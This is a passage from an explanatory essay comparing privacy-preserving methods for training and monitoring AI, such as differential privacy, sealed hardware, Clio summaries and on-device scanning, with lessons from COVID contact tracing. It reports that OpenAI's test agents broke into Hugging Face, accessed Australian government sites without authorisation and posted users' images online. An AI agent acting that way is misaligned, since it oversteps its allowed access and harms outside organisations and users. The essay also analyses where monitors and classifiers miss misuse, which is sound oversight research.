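|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy: school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The researchers concluded that private training at the time produced models comparable to ordinary ones from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 is a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not explain the whole gap between them. Private training needs very large batches to reduce the effect of the noise, and VaultGemma used about 518,000 pieces of text for each update to the model.

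In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation. The researchers tested it with about a million samples of its training data, using the usual 50-token prompts, and found no exact or near-exact matches. Every ordinary Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text.

VaultGemma's guarantee of an ε of at most 2 covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, rather than a person. A regular chatbot user would contribute many sequences. Ten would raise the limit on that user's combined influence to an ε of 20, which allows a ratio of about 485 million between the probabilities of a training outcome with and without their data. Copies of the same text count as separate sequences. Gboard's guarantees cover everything one user contributes, so its ε values are not comparable with VaultGemma's.

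Later evidence suggests that standard tests understate how much differential privacy weakens a model. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had models write encyclopaedia articles and checked each statement against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's statements were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, about the same as VaultGemma, although Wikipedia had no articles on these topics when OpenAI trained it.

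They also took GPT-J, an ordinary model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on newer Wikipedia articles with and without privacy.

| Articles | Before further training | Ordinary training | Private training (ε = 16) | Private training (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 52.1% correct | 56.1% | 53.6% | 53.5% |
| AI | 32.9% correct | 37.7% | 33.8% | 31.6% |

The losses were small in absolute terms but large relative to the gains from ordinary training. On science, the model with an ε of 8 kept about a third of the improvement from ordinary training. On AI, where many articles described products too new to appear in GPT-J's training data, it kept none. Private training did not damage what the model had already learned.

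In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 facts about invented places. Without noise, it could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. The experiment was small, and larger datasets can tolerate more noise.

Differential privacy is meant to stop a model from learning a fact that only one person mentioned. But the model then generates a false statement instead of leaving the fact out, because the noise that differential privacy adds spreads probability over more possible words, including wrong ones. Differential privacy therefore suits a keyboard, which learns phrases that many people type, much better than a chatbot that has to learn about a rare disease or an obscure software fault from the few users who mention it.

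### Training inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment lets a company hold the data in one place without being able to read it. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, designed at Google partly to solve a problem with differential privacy. Until then, either each phone had to add so much noise that the results suffered, or users had to trust the company's server to add the noise.

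In this design, the phone encrypts its data before uploading it and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A separate program, running in sealed hardware, holds the decryption keys. Before releasing a key to a program on the server, this key manager checks that the program is on the list and running in genuine sealed hardware. An approved program might sum the data and release only the total, with noise added.

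The phone and the key manager rely on attestation, in which the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the exact software it is running. Anyone can compare this with the fingerprint of published code. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system built on Intel's sealed hardware in which the phone makes this check before any data leaves it. Attestation proves which program is running, but someone has to read the code to determine whether it is harmless, and most users cannot do that.

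Google has used these systems mainly for analysis, starting with Gboard. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a way to find new words that users are typing. In October 2025, Google extended the method to Recorder, a phone app that transcribes speech. According to *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), the app encrypts some transcripts from users who have turned on "Improve for everyone" and sends them to sealed servers. A Gemma 3 model there sorts the transcripts into topics, such as reminders or business meetings. Google receives only the totals, with an ε of 1 for each user.

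Recorder's developers can change the question they ask the model without changing the privacy guarantee. Even a question meant to single out one user would produce only a noisy total. Being able to change the question this way removes one drawback of the American exposure notification analytics, in which every new question required a new measurement on the phones.

The same hardware could train models far too large for phones, since the server would do the heavy calculation. Using it doesn't by itself reduce a model's quality, because the calculation is the same, but it does limit speed and scale. Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, in June 2026 show that Google's systems of this kind still ran only on ordinary processors, with a 4-billion-parameter model and up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. Models with more than 20 billion parameters remained a challenge.

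Newer chips may remove part of this obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the speed of language models on NVIDIA's B200 chips with confidential computing switched on and off. A well-configured system lost only 1% to 3% of its speed when answering requests, although standard software lost 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology.

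Sealed hardware has known weaknesses. The company that might want to read the data also physically controls the machines, and researchers regularly find side channels, which are ways to infer what the hardware is doing from outward signs such as its timing or memory use. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find more, so Google's newest system also encrypts the individual values inside the hardware. Without that encryption, a successful attack could expose many users at once, much as a stolen server key would have done in France's ROBERT system.

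Sealed hardware might have prevented the leak of the 53 ChatGPT images, because a key manager would have refused any agent that was not on the approved list. It would not have helped if the approved program had itself been an agent with an internet connection. The hardware also does not stop a model from memorising its training data, and the finished model can reproduce that data after it leaves the hardware unless the training also included clipping and noise.

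### Synthetic data guided by signals from phones

A company can also train on invented text and use real data only to decide which inventions are realistic. Apple described such a method in 2025 for features that summarise emails:

1. Apple has a language model write a large set of made-up emails, such as an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30.
2. It converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
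3. Each device makes embeddings of a few recent emails and finds the closest made-up one.
4. The device reports its choice with random noise, and Apple can see only which made-up emails devices chose most often.
5. Apple uses the popular ones as training or test data, or writes variations, perhaps with football in place of tennis, and repeats the process.

This method is the closest of these to decentralised contact tracing. A server sends out a list, and each device compares it with private records that stay on the device. A contact-tracing phone used the result only to warn its owner, but here the device sends a noisy answer back.

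Apple was already using a simpler version for Genmoji, a feature that makes custom emoji from a description. Apple asks random devices whether they have seen a particular phrase, and the devices sometimes answer at random. Hundreds of people have to use a phrase before Apple can discover it. The email method was running in test versions of Apple's software, and the company planned to extend it to other users who had opted in. Apple did not say how many devices took part, what ε it used or how much the summaries improved.

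Xu and Zhang report that Google asked a large language model to rewrite public web text as phone conversations, without using any private data. When Google first trained a small keyboard model on this text, the model's next-word predictions were 22.8% more accurate than when it started with ordinary web text. Private training on real typing still brought a significant further improvement, so the synthetic text could not replace that training.

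Google then used the small, privately trained models to identify which synthetic examples most resembled real typing. It gave those examples more weight when it trained the larger language model behind Gboard's proofreading feature. Users' typing thus influenced the larger model indirectly, without that model training on their text. Any quirks in their typing that the small models did not learn would not be passed on to the larger one.

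*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods which refine synthetic text over many rounds demand a lot from phones. In one such method, each participant's phone has to compare thousands of candidate texts with the user's own in every round, and the process can take hours. The paper's alternative needs each user to take part at most twice. Phones first help two separate servers identify common kinds of text, then contribute to a noisy average embedding for each kind. A program turns these averages back into text. On four test datasets, the results were about as useful as those of the best method that collects everyone's text centrally. The method is still at the research stage, and it depends on the two servers' operators not working together.

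Bao and colleagues also note that differential privacy limits how much one person's text can change the probability of an output, but the output may still happen to resemble someone's unusual message. They added a rule that makes synthetic text unlikely to resemble any rare message. The rule protects people with unusual problems, but developers will learn less about those problems.

Synthetic data can show a chatbot's developer what people commonly ask, but not whether the model's answers helped. Apple's method also chooses among messages that its language model has already written, so a kind of request missing from those messages can be represented only by the closest match.

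### Whether chatbots use these methods

No company behind a leading chat model appears to have announced using any of these methods to train it on users' conversations. OpenAI trains on the conversations themselves after removing account details. Apple says it does not use its users' private data or interactions to train its main models. VaultGemma had private training from the start, but on documents rather than conversations. Gboard's proofreader is closer, since private signals from users shaped a large language model, but it only corrects text.

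Some related services protect conversations without training on them. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, by Google researchers Knop and Liu (2025), proposes using differential privacy to group chatbot conversations and extract keywords, producing a summary of common uses for the company's staff to read.

Private inference protects a request while a model answers it. Google's Private AI Compute, for example, sends the request to sealed servers, where administrators cannot access the programs that handle it. With such a service, the Copenhagen researchers could have checked which programs were able to read their unpublished work. But private inference does not cover how the model was trained, so a company could offer it for a model trained on pooled conversations.

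The obstacles to private training differ by method. Federated learning on phones is too small in scale for chat models. Sealed hardware could already keep employees and stray agents away from the text with little loss of quality, at least for models of moderate size, but the model could still memorise the text. Clipping and noise prevent most memorisation, but in the GPT-J experiment they also removed most of what the model would have gained from training. That experiment used encyclopaedia articles, which are full of facts that appear only once or twice. Conversations also contain patterns that many users share, such as how long an answer should be, and a model should still learn these much better despite the noise. A developer could test this by training the same chat model on the same conversations with and without clipping and noise, but no company has published such a comparison.

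## Monitoring AI use for harm while limiting what the monitor sees

A decentralised contact-tracing app could privately warn a user who had been exposed to the virus, but a private warning is no use against a user who is planning a fraud with a chatbot. Someone else has to find out, and to stop the fraud they usually need to know which account is involved.

Some misuse is also visible only across many accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes many accounts asking Anthropic's model, Claude, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and the company removed them. A company that could not compare accounts would have missed this, much as a decentralised server could not tell whether two patients had met.

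### Watching a company's own agents

The best recent argument for central logs comes from monitoring AI agents, not users. OpenAI searched its records for other incidents after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during tests of their hacking ability. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, reports that the records total 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, and that the search costs more than $500,000 a day. One person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain English text, according to 凤凰网's *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (2026), a Chinese news report based on The Guardian's coverage. OpenAI therefore uses AI to help with the search, which focuses on agents that accessed or changed websites or handled passwords and other credentials.

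Stored logs let a company look for events that nobody noticed at the time. Constantin reported that by late September the review had led OpenAI to notify dozens of outside organisations, including governments and universities. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June.

However, the logs did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a test in which agents were using an internal server as a message board, and decided that the test did not need to stop. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July.

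Collecting more data would probably not have helped, since staff had seen the warning signs in June. OpenAI thinks the automated checks on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system for monitoring the company's internal agents that starts with automated checks and ends with a human response.

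Logs of test agents usually raise few privacy concerns, because no user is involved. OpenAI was able to give Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, whereas outside researchers who studied Claude's users in 2026 saw only summaries and totals. OpenAI still controlled what the outside investigators examined. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and also investigated the break-in, notes that OpenAI limited METR's review to events between 26 June and 13 July.

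The distinction between agents and users matters less once an agent handles people's data. If Alice asks an agent to answer her email, a full log of its work will contain her email. The agents that posted 53 ChatGPT users' images online were working in a research environment, so internal work can involve user data too. A company can keep complete logs of agents that work on invented data without deciding how much it should keep about its users.

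### Full logs and automated classifiers

Full logs give investigators the most information. OpenAI can keep conversations, let staff read some of them and pass data to the authorities. This can help stop serious harm, but it also means that a stranger could read an innocent person's conversation because of a false suspicion.

Human reviewers cannot read every message users send to an AI system. Tamkin and colleagues point out that users send millions a day and that reviewing them is repetitive and sometimes distressing. Companies therefore use classifiers, programs that score conversations for signs of harm. A company could keep only the conversations that a classifier flags and delete the rest.

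Suppose, with invented figures, that users have 10 million conversations in a week and 100 of them are seriously harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

| | Number of conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

The company could delete 99.9% of the conversations, which would be a large gain in privacy. But fewer than one in 100 of the conversations it kept would be harmful, so reviewers would mostly read the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

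Wrong flags also affect some users more than others. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV, probably because CVs contain many personal details. The classifiers also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and harmless programming questions related to security. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group, which was about role-play on sensitive themes without limits.

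The researchers found these errors by having Claude rate a random sample of 500,000 conversations for signs of harm and comparing its ratings with the classifiers' decisions. This requires conversations that the classifiers did not flag. A company that deleted them all immediately could still count its false alarms, but would struggle to learn what it had missed. Keeping a small random sample for a short time would solve much of this problem, though the company would have to store some harmless conversations.

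Anthropic ran safety analyses on part of the traffic from developers using its API, but it excluded certain accounts, including trusted organisations with Zero Retention agreements. This protects customers with confidential data, but Anthropic has to rely more on its judgement of who those customers are.

### Clio's summaries of many conversations

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Most of the work is done by Claude itself:

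1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers questions about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
2. A program turns the answers into embeddings and groups the similar ones.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, again without private information.
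5. Claude checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Analysts see only what is left.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's grouping on 19,476 invented conversations covering 20 broad topics and spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it assigned 84% correctly. The researchers attribute part of the difference to Claude's tendency to avoid these subjects, which also made the invented conversations worse. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49, so expense is unlikely to stop a company from using the method.

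They also measured how much private information survived each stage, using 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the originals contained information that could identify a person or a small group. After the first stage this fell to about 1.5%, and the final summaries contained none. A program based on a language model made these judgements. It was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but it may miss the same private details that a similar model failed to remove.

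Later tests have produced conflicting results on how safe the summaries are. In August 2026 Anthropic published summaries from studies by three outside research groups, each covering about 250,000 conversations, two with its chatbot and one with its coding tool. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from this material and failed. They did link one of the summarised groups to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio, and they argue that the audit did not rule out attacks like theirs. Anthropic considers such an attack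 possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort.

Even a correct summary can reveal a single case by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which users' frustration was low in 70% and medium in 29%. If the only other category is "high", one user was highly frustrated. Anthropic does not count this as a breach unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or organisation.

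The summaries can also mislead readers. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong, and the totals will exaggerate the harm. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a summary.

### What Clio gives up when Anthropic uses it for safety

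When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts, and designated reviewers can read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules. For other uses of Clio, Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees have no access to raw conversations and that Clio never analyses a specific person's behaviour.

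This is strong evidence that privacy-preserving summaries alone did not meet the company's safety needs. Grouping was still useful because it directed reviewers to suspicious patterns. Besides the keyword requests, it led them to accounts that used the same complicated prompt for explicit role-play and to others reselling access to Claude. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after it released a model that could operate a computer, and in the months before the 2024 US elections.

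Some of this work can be done less intrusively. During the 2026 research studies, Anthropic passed summaries of apparent misuse to its safety team without giving the outside researchers any conversations. The team can learn from a summary that a type of misuse is common and that a classifier needs improving, but not whose account to close.

Clio is also poor at finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues caution that it finds patterns across many conversations and is not useful for detecting "a single example of extreme misuse". It cannot prove that a type of misuse is absent, and Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on how Clio grouped conversations.

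### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Clio's designers thought differential privacy would be difficult to apply to detailed written summaries, so they combined several imperfect safeguards. *Urania* (2025) describes a system that avoids this difficulty by summarising conversations from keywords that several of them share. The system also adds noise, so it can limit how much any one conversation affects the result.

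A company can run this kind of analysis in sealed hardware so that its staff never see the conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that combines language models, differentially private totals and sealed hardware to help developers find common uses and failures. Google's analysis of transcripts from its Recorder app works this way.

The guarantee that protects an innocent user also protects a dangerous one. Suppose a monitoring system satisfies differential privacy with an ε of 1 for each user and a negligible δ, and that it raises an alarm whenever its results look suspicious. Then:

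P(alarm with Bob's data) ≤ 2.7 × P(alarm without Bob's data)

If the alarm would go off 1% of the time without Bob's conversations, including them can raise that to 2.7% at most. To have a 50% chance of raising an alarm when Bob plans an attack, the system would have to raise one at least 18% of the time without his data. A better language model cannot change this limit, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy. A differentially private monitor can therefore detect something many people are doing, but it cannot reliably detect one person doing it.

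A company could run an ordinary classifier inside sealed hardware, without differential privacy, and release only flagged conversations, so that staff could not browse the rest. The classifier would make the same mistakes as it would elsewhere, but outsiders could use attestation to check which program had access to the conversations.

### Scanning on the device

Running the check on the user's own phone, as decentralised contact tracing did, is not enough to make it private. Client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device for prohibited material, shows why.

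Many online services already scan what users upload. To find known images of child sexual abuse, they often use perceptual hashing, which turns an image into a short fingerprint that stays much the same if someone resizes the image. Organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain supply lists of fingerprints, so a company can look for the images without storing them. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the server can no longer check its images against the list. Client-side scanning does this check on the phone, before the message is encrypted or after it has arrived.

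Supporters argue that this lets people keep encrypted messaging while still allowing the police to investigate serious crimes. If the phone finds nothing, little or no information leaves it. The case is strongest for known abuse images. Almost everyone agrees that this material is illegal, and a service that cannot scan for it may have to rely on user complaints and data about who contacted whom.

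Apple announced a plan of this kind in August 2021. The system would have searched only for abuse images illegal under international treaty, and would have used cryptography to keep information about other images from leaking. Users could have avoided the scan by not backing up their photos to iCloud, Apple's online storage service.

Two months later, 14 security researchers set out their objections in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). One of them, Carmela Troncoso, had helped to design DP-3T. The group thought Apple had done its best, with some of the top experts in the field, but had still not produced a secure and trustworthy system.

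Their main concern was function creep. "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them," they wrote. A phone compares fingerprints in the same way whether the list contains abuse images or a leaflet that a government dislikes, and its owner cannot tell the difference. They argued that only policy prevented the list from being expanded, and that scanning other formats, such as text and video, would require only a software update. The European Union's discussions of targeted content already included terrorism and organised crime.

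They also doubted that scanning would catch many criminals, because knowledgeable people could evade it. Everyone else would still have software on their phone that hostile governments, criminals or an abusive partner might exploit. They concluded that the law should treat scanning everyone's devices as it treats wiretapping.

The warning about function creep was a prediction, like the warnings in the April 2020 open letter, though Singapore's use of TraceTogether data gives it some support. A list used for scanning on a server can grow too, so this objection does not show that scanning photos on a phone is worse than scanning the same photos on a server. It is much stronger against scanning material that would otherwise have stayed private. Abelson and colleagues make a good case that Apple's limits depended on Apple's decisions, but this only partly answers the child-protection argument,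 because encryption without scanning does make known images harder to find.

In both contact tracing and scanning, a server distributes a list and the phone checks it against private records. A GAEN phone can match a published key only if it was near the phone that broadcast the identifiers, and it gives the result to its owner. A scanning phone can match whatever is on the list, and a match may go to the authorities. GAEN's privacy therefore depends on who receives the result and how little the comparison can be used for.

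For a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, scanning conversations on the phone would add little privacy, since the company receives them anyway. Scanning on the phone matters more for AI models that run entirely there. A check that blocks harmful answers and reports nothing could reduce misuse without exposing the user, but one that reports the user would raise the same objections as Apple's plan.

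### One harmful question from 1,000 accounts

Suppose that 1,000 accounts each ask a chatbot one part of a harmful question, and each part looks harmless alone. The company handles 10 million conversations that week. Its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, and the company runs Clio on a random sample of one million conversations. The table uses these invented figures to show what each design could detect.

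| Design | What the company could notice |
|---|---|
| Full logs with human review | All 1,000 requests and the accounts behind them, if someone knew what to search for; a person who read 1,000 conversations at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one |
| Classifier that keeps only flagged cases | About one request, flagged by mistake like any other harmless conversation |
| Clio with its privacy limits | A group of up to about 100 related requests, without account names, if they resemble one another |
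| Clio as used for safety | The same group, with links to the accounts |
| Sealed hardware with differential privacy | A rise of about 1,000 in requests on a topic, without account names |
| Check on each device | Nothing, because each device sees only one harmless part |

Two of these entries depend heavily on what other users are doing. An extra 1,000 people asking about the topic in a week will stand out if 500 normally ask, but if 50,000 do, the increase is only 2% and may look like ordinary variation. Clio has a similar problem if the requests resemble common harmless ones, since it may put them in large ordinary groups.

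Full logs are most useful after an incident. If the police find one of the requests on a suspect's computer, the company can search for the others, as OpenAI searched months of agent records after the Hugging Face break-in. Under the other designs, the company can recover only what it chose to keep at the time. Deleting conversations after a few weeks instead of immediately would preserve some of the ability to search, but during those weeks the company would hold the kind of central store that the DP-3T team wanted to avoid.

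In principle, a program in sealed hardware could compare all the accounts and release account names only if a large enough group looked suspicious. Outsiders could check the program's rule and detect a change to it. They would still have to agree on what counts as suspicious, because 1,000 students with the same chemistry homework might look very similar to a suspicious group.

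## Who decides where the data goes

A design that limits what a server's operator can learn protects people only if the operator adopts it. In 2020 Apple and Google could insist on such a design, because a tracing app could not work reliably on most phones without their help. Governments that wanted that help had to accept the companies' conditions.

### What Apple and Google allowed

France tried hardest to avoid those conditions. It asked Apple to lift the iPhone's limits on background Bluetooth in time for its app's planned release on 11 May 2020, according to Engadget's *France asks Apple to lift Bluetooth limits to further its coronavirus tracker*. French officials said Apple refused. In early May they accused the company of undermining the country's fight against the virus, according to NDTV's *France accuses Apple of refusing help with StopCovid app*. France released its centralised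 app in June anyway.

Governments that chose GAEN had to follow detailed rules. In its terms of 4 May, Google (2020) set these conditions, among others, for Android apps:

- Only a government health authority, or someone acting for it, could publish an app, and each country could normally have only one.
- The app could serve only the response to COVID-19. The terms specifically excluded law enforcement and the policing of quarantine.
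- It could not request access to the phone's location, and it needed Google's approval to request access to contacts or stored files.
- The health authority could keep patients' keys for no more than 30 days.
- Users had to be free to uninstall the app, and could not be required to give personal data in return for warnings.

VentureBeat's *Apple and Google prohibit location tracking in new contact tracing guidelines* reports that the two companies each released guidelines on the same day, and that both banned location data and limited each country to one app. On 21 May, Google told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it needed to make sure governments respected its terms before an app was released (openparliament.ca, 2020).

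Google's terms also made the health authority "solely responsible" for complying with data protection law and stated that Google had no role in determining why or how an app processed personal data. That statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the terms, which dictate the app's purpose and much of what it may collect.

Other limits were part of the software. In early versions of GAEN, a phone would not release a day's key until the day was over, which made replay attacks harder. But a patient who uploaded keys on Thursday afternoon could still infect someone that evening. Troncoso and colleagues explain that most apps therefore had to upload the last key the next day without involving the user again. This required a second authorisation, which someone might misuse to upload keys that did not belong to the patient. Health authorities had to redesign their upload procedures because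 of a security decision that Apple and Google had made.

Veale (2020), in *Data Justice and COVID-19*, points out that a restriction in code also binds the companies. If a government presses them to remove it, they cannot do so quickly, because changing how an operating system handles a phone's sensors takes time. A rule about which apps they will accept is easier to waive.

### The blocked NHS update

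In April 2021 the two companies used such a rule against the British government. People in England and Wales could already scan a code at a restaurant or shop with the NHS app, and the phone kept a list of their visits. If a local authority identified a venue as a source of infection, every phone received the venue's details and checked them against its own list.

An update due on 8 April would have asked users who tested positive to upload their lists. If several of them had visited the same place, the service could have advised other visitors to book a test without waiting for the local authority. Users could have refused to upload their lists. *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* (Meyer, 2021) reports that the companies blocked the update anyway because they did not let GAEN apps collect location data. Silicon Republic's *Why have Apple and Google blocked the NHS Covid app update?*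 traces the rule to a promise in the companies' joint Q&A. The health department said it had delayed the feature and was still discussing improvements with its partners.

Apple and Google's policy, rather than decentralised matching, protected the list of visits. The app had recorded the visits itself, and nothing in the protocol stopped it from uploading them. The companies could have made an exception to the policy, which applied only to apps that used GAEN. Scotland had let people share their visit histories through a separate check-in app since December 2020 without breaking the rule.

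### How far the two companies decided the outcome

Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, thinks the companies' market power was decisive. In the same book as Veale, she attributes the adoption of their system across almost all of Europe to the "soft power of their stranglehold on the smartphone market". Britain's reversal supports this view more clearly than Germany's.

Governments had another reason to choose the same design as their neighbours. Veale notes that centralised and decentralised apps were largely incompatible, so a traveller's app might not exchange warnings with apps abroad. Each country that adopted GAEN therefore made it harder for the next to choose a different design.

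The DP-3T researchers still mattered because they influenced Apple and Google. Edwards gives them at least part of the credit for Apple's decision, and Salathé said that the joint system contained most of what they had proposed. More than 40 apps eventually used GAEN, so the researchers got much of their design into those apps without having to persuade each country separately.

### Less data, more power

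Tamar Sharon, a philosopher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, worried that Apple and Google could gain power even if their contact tracing system protected privacy perfectly. *Blind-sided by privacy?* (Sharon, 2020) draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's theory of justice, which holds that success in one sphere of life, such as business, should not give someone an advantage in another, such as politics or medical care. Sharon accepts that the companies had a legitimate advantage in making digital products, but objects that they converted it into influence over health policy, where she thinks medical expertise and democratic accountability should count.

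She calls this "sphere transgression" and gives examples from the companies' dealings with governments. French officials looked for a way to make their centralised app work, but the companies would support only decentralised ones. A representative of the Latvian government, which adopted GAEN, described talks with the companies as running into "a Silicon Valley-built brick wall".

Sharon argues that good privacy protection can make such a transfer of power easier. Experts who might otherwise have opposed Google's involvement in disease control praised GAEN because it met their demands. She also thinks that people who equated a central server with surveillance overlooked medical reasons for having one. Bluetooth signals pass through walls, for example, and some health officials wanted to check contacts centrally before sending warnings. Human tracers also make sure that people have food and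 childcare while they isolate, which an app notification does not do.

Veale reached a similar conclusion, although he had helped design DP-3T. He wrote that the protocol preserved confidentiality, but this "doesn't mean it doesn't wield power". His example was Google's experiments with federated learning in its Chrome browser. A program on people's devices could personalise or target what they see while little or no data leaves the device. The company would know less about each individual but could still influence people much as before.

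This criticism applies directly to AI, because private training limits who can see the data but does not determine who controls the model. A chatbot company could train its model in sealed hardware, never read a conversation, and still decide how the model answers millions of people's questions about medicine or politics.

Sharon's explanation of where the companies' power came from is less convincing. She emphasises digital expertise, but France had capable cryptographers and a detailed protocol. It lacked access to the phone's Bluetooth. This affects the remedy, because more skilled engineers would not have got France past Apple's restriction. Troncoso and colleagues want governments to build up their own software skills, but they also want alternatives to phone platforms on which Apple and Google alone control how apps reach users and receive updates.

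Defenders of the companies reply that the same control protected people from governments. Techdirt's *The Case For Contact Tracing Apps* argues that Google and Apple operate in nearly every country, so their policies must be "robust to the worst civil liberties environments". Opening Bluetooth to a centralised French app might have made it harder for the companies to refuse an authoritarian government. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, told Meyer's readers to worry about the companies' power over the NHS app, but also about the government's "propensity to grab surveillance powers".

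The reply is persuasive about the result, because a GAEN app gave the health authority no central list of contacts for the police to demand, and this protection did not require a new law in each country. But voters could not remove Apple or Google if they disagreed with a decision, and the companies could later have relaxed the terms that made the system acceptable.

Governments also had legal powers over the companies, but Veale observes that those who complained about lost sovereignty showed little interest in using them. He had reservations about them doing so, since states might also use greater control over phones to demand the removal of end-to-end encryption.

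### Who could restrain an AI company

Apple and Google mainly restricted what other organisations could collect. An AI company that adopted a similar design would be restricting its own collection, and giving up data it expects would improve its models. *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine* identifies conflicts of interest as one of the most common problems when technology companies work in public health. A company that decides how much user data its own models need has the same kind of conflict.

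Phone makers could limit some of this collection. If Alice wants an AI agent to read Bob's messages on her phone, the operating system can block access or allow it on conditions. Apple and Google could forbid developers from training on those messages, as they forbade tracing apps from collecting locations. They have much less influence over what Alice types into a chatbot, because she knowingly sends it to the chatbot's servers.

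However, both companies also develop AI models. A rule that keeps messages away from competing agents would protect Bob, but it could also favour the phone maker's own assistant. Checking whether that assistant has to obey the same rule would be a useful test.

Business customers have some leverage too. A hospital can refuse to sign a contract that allows training on its records, but a patient who uses a free chatbot at home can only accept the company's terms or go elsewhere.

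### Why the law did not settle the design

Data protection law can restrain a company or a government that would prefer to collect more. The data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. *Digital Contact Tracing Service* (Holzapfel, Karl and colleagues, 2020), which proposed its own decentralised app, compared the two designs on legal grounds and preferred decentralisation because it was more proportionate and needed less data.

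The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, was more cautious. It wrote to the European Commission in April 2020 that either central or local storage could be valid with adequate security, but that the decentralised solution was "more in line with the minimisation principle" (EDPB, 2020). Its *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* (2020), adopted on 21 April, moved this preference to a footnote. In the main text, the Board called both approaches viable and told developers to consider each carefully.

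Three days later the French regulator accepted a centralised app in principle. CNIL's *Deliberation N°. 2020-046 of April 24, 2020 delivering an opinion* (2020) described a list of the people someone had been near as a strong infringement of privacy that only the protection of health could justify. The app therefore had to be voluntary, temporary and useful. The regulator also wanted strong protection for the server's encryption keys, possibly involving independent third parties.

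It even saw a privacy advantage in ROBERT, whose server did not hold a list of infected users. DP-3T instead published patients' keys and kept their contacts off the server. Each design minimised data about different people, and the legal principle of data minimisation does not specify whose data matters more.

One option in the French plans was to send some false alerts, so that a real alert would reveal less about who was infected. The regulator rejected this under another legal principle, accuracy, because people who had never been at risk might isolate themselves. The same objection could have applied to the noise that Romijnders and colleagues added to risk scores, if it had led to unnecessary warnings.

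Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues (2021) argue in *Covid-19 and tracing methodologies* that the dispute over competing architectures distracted people from wider questions about the good of society.

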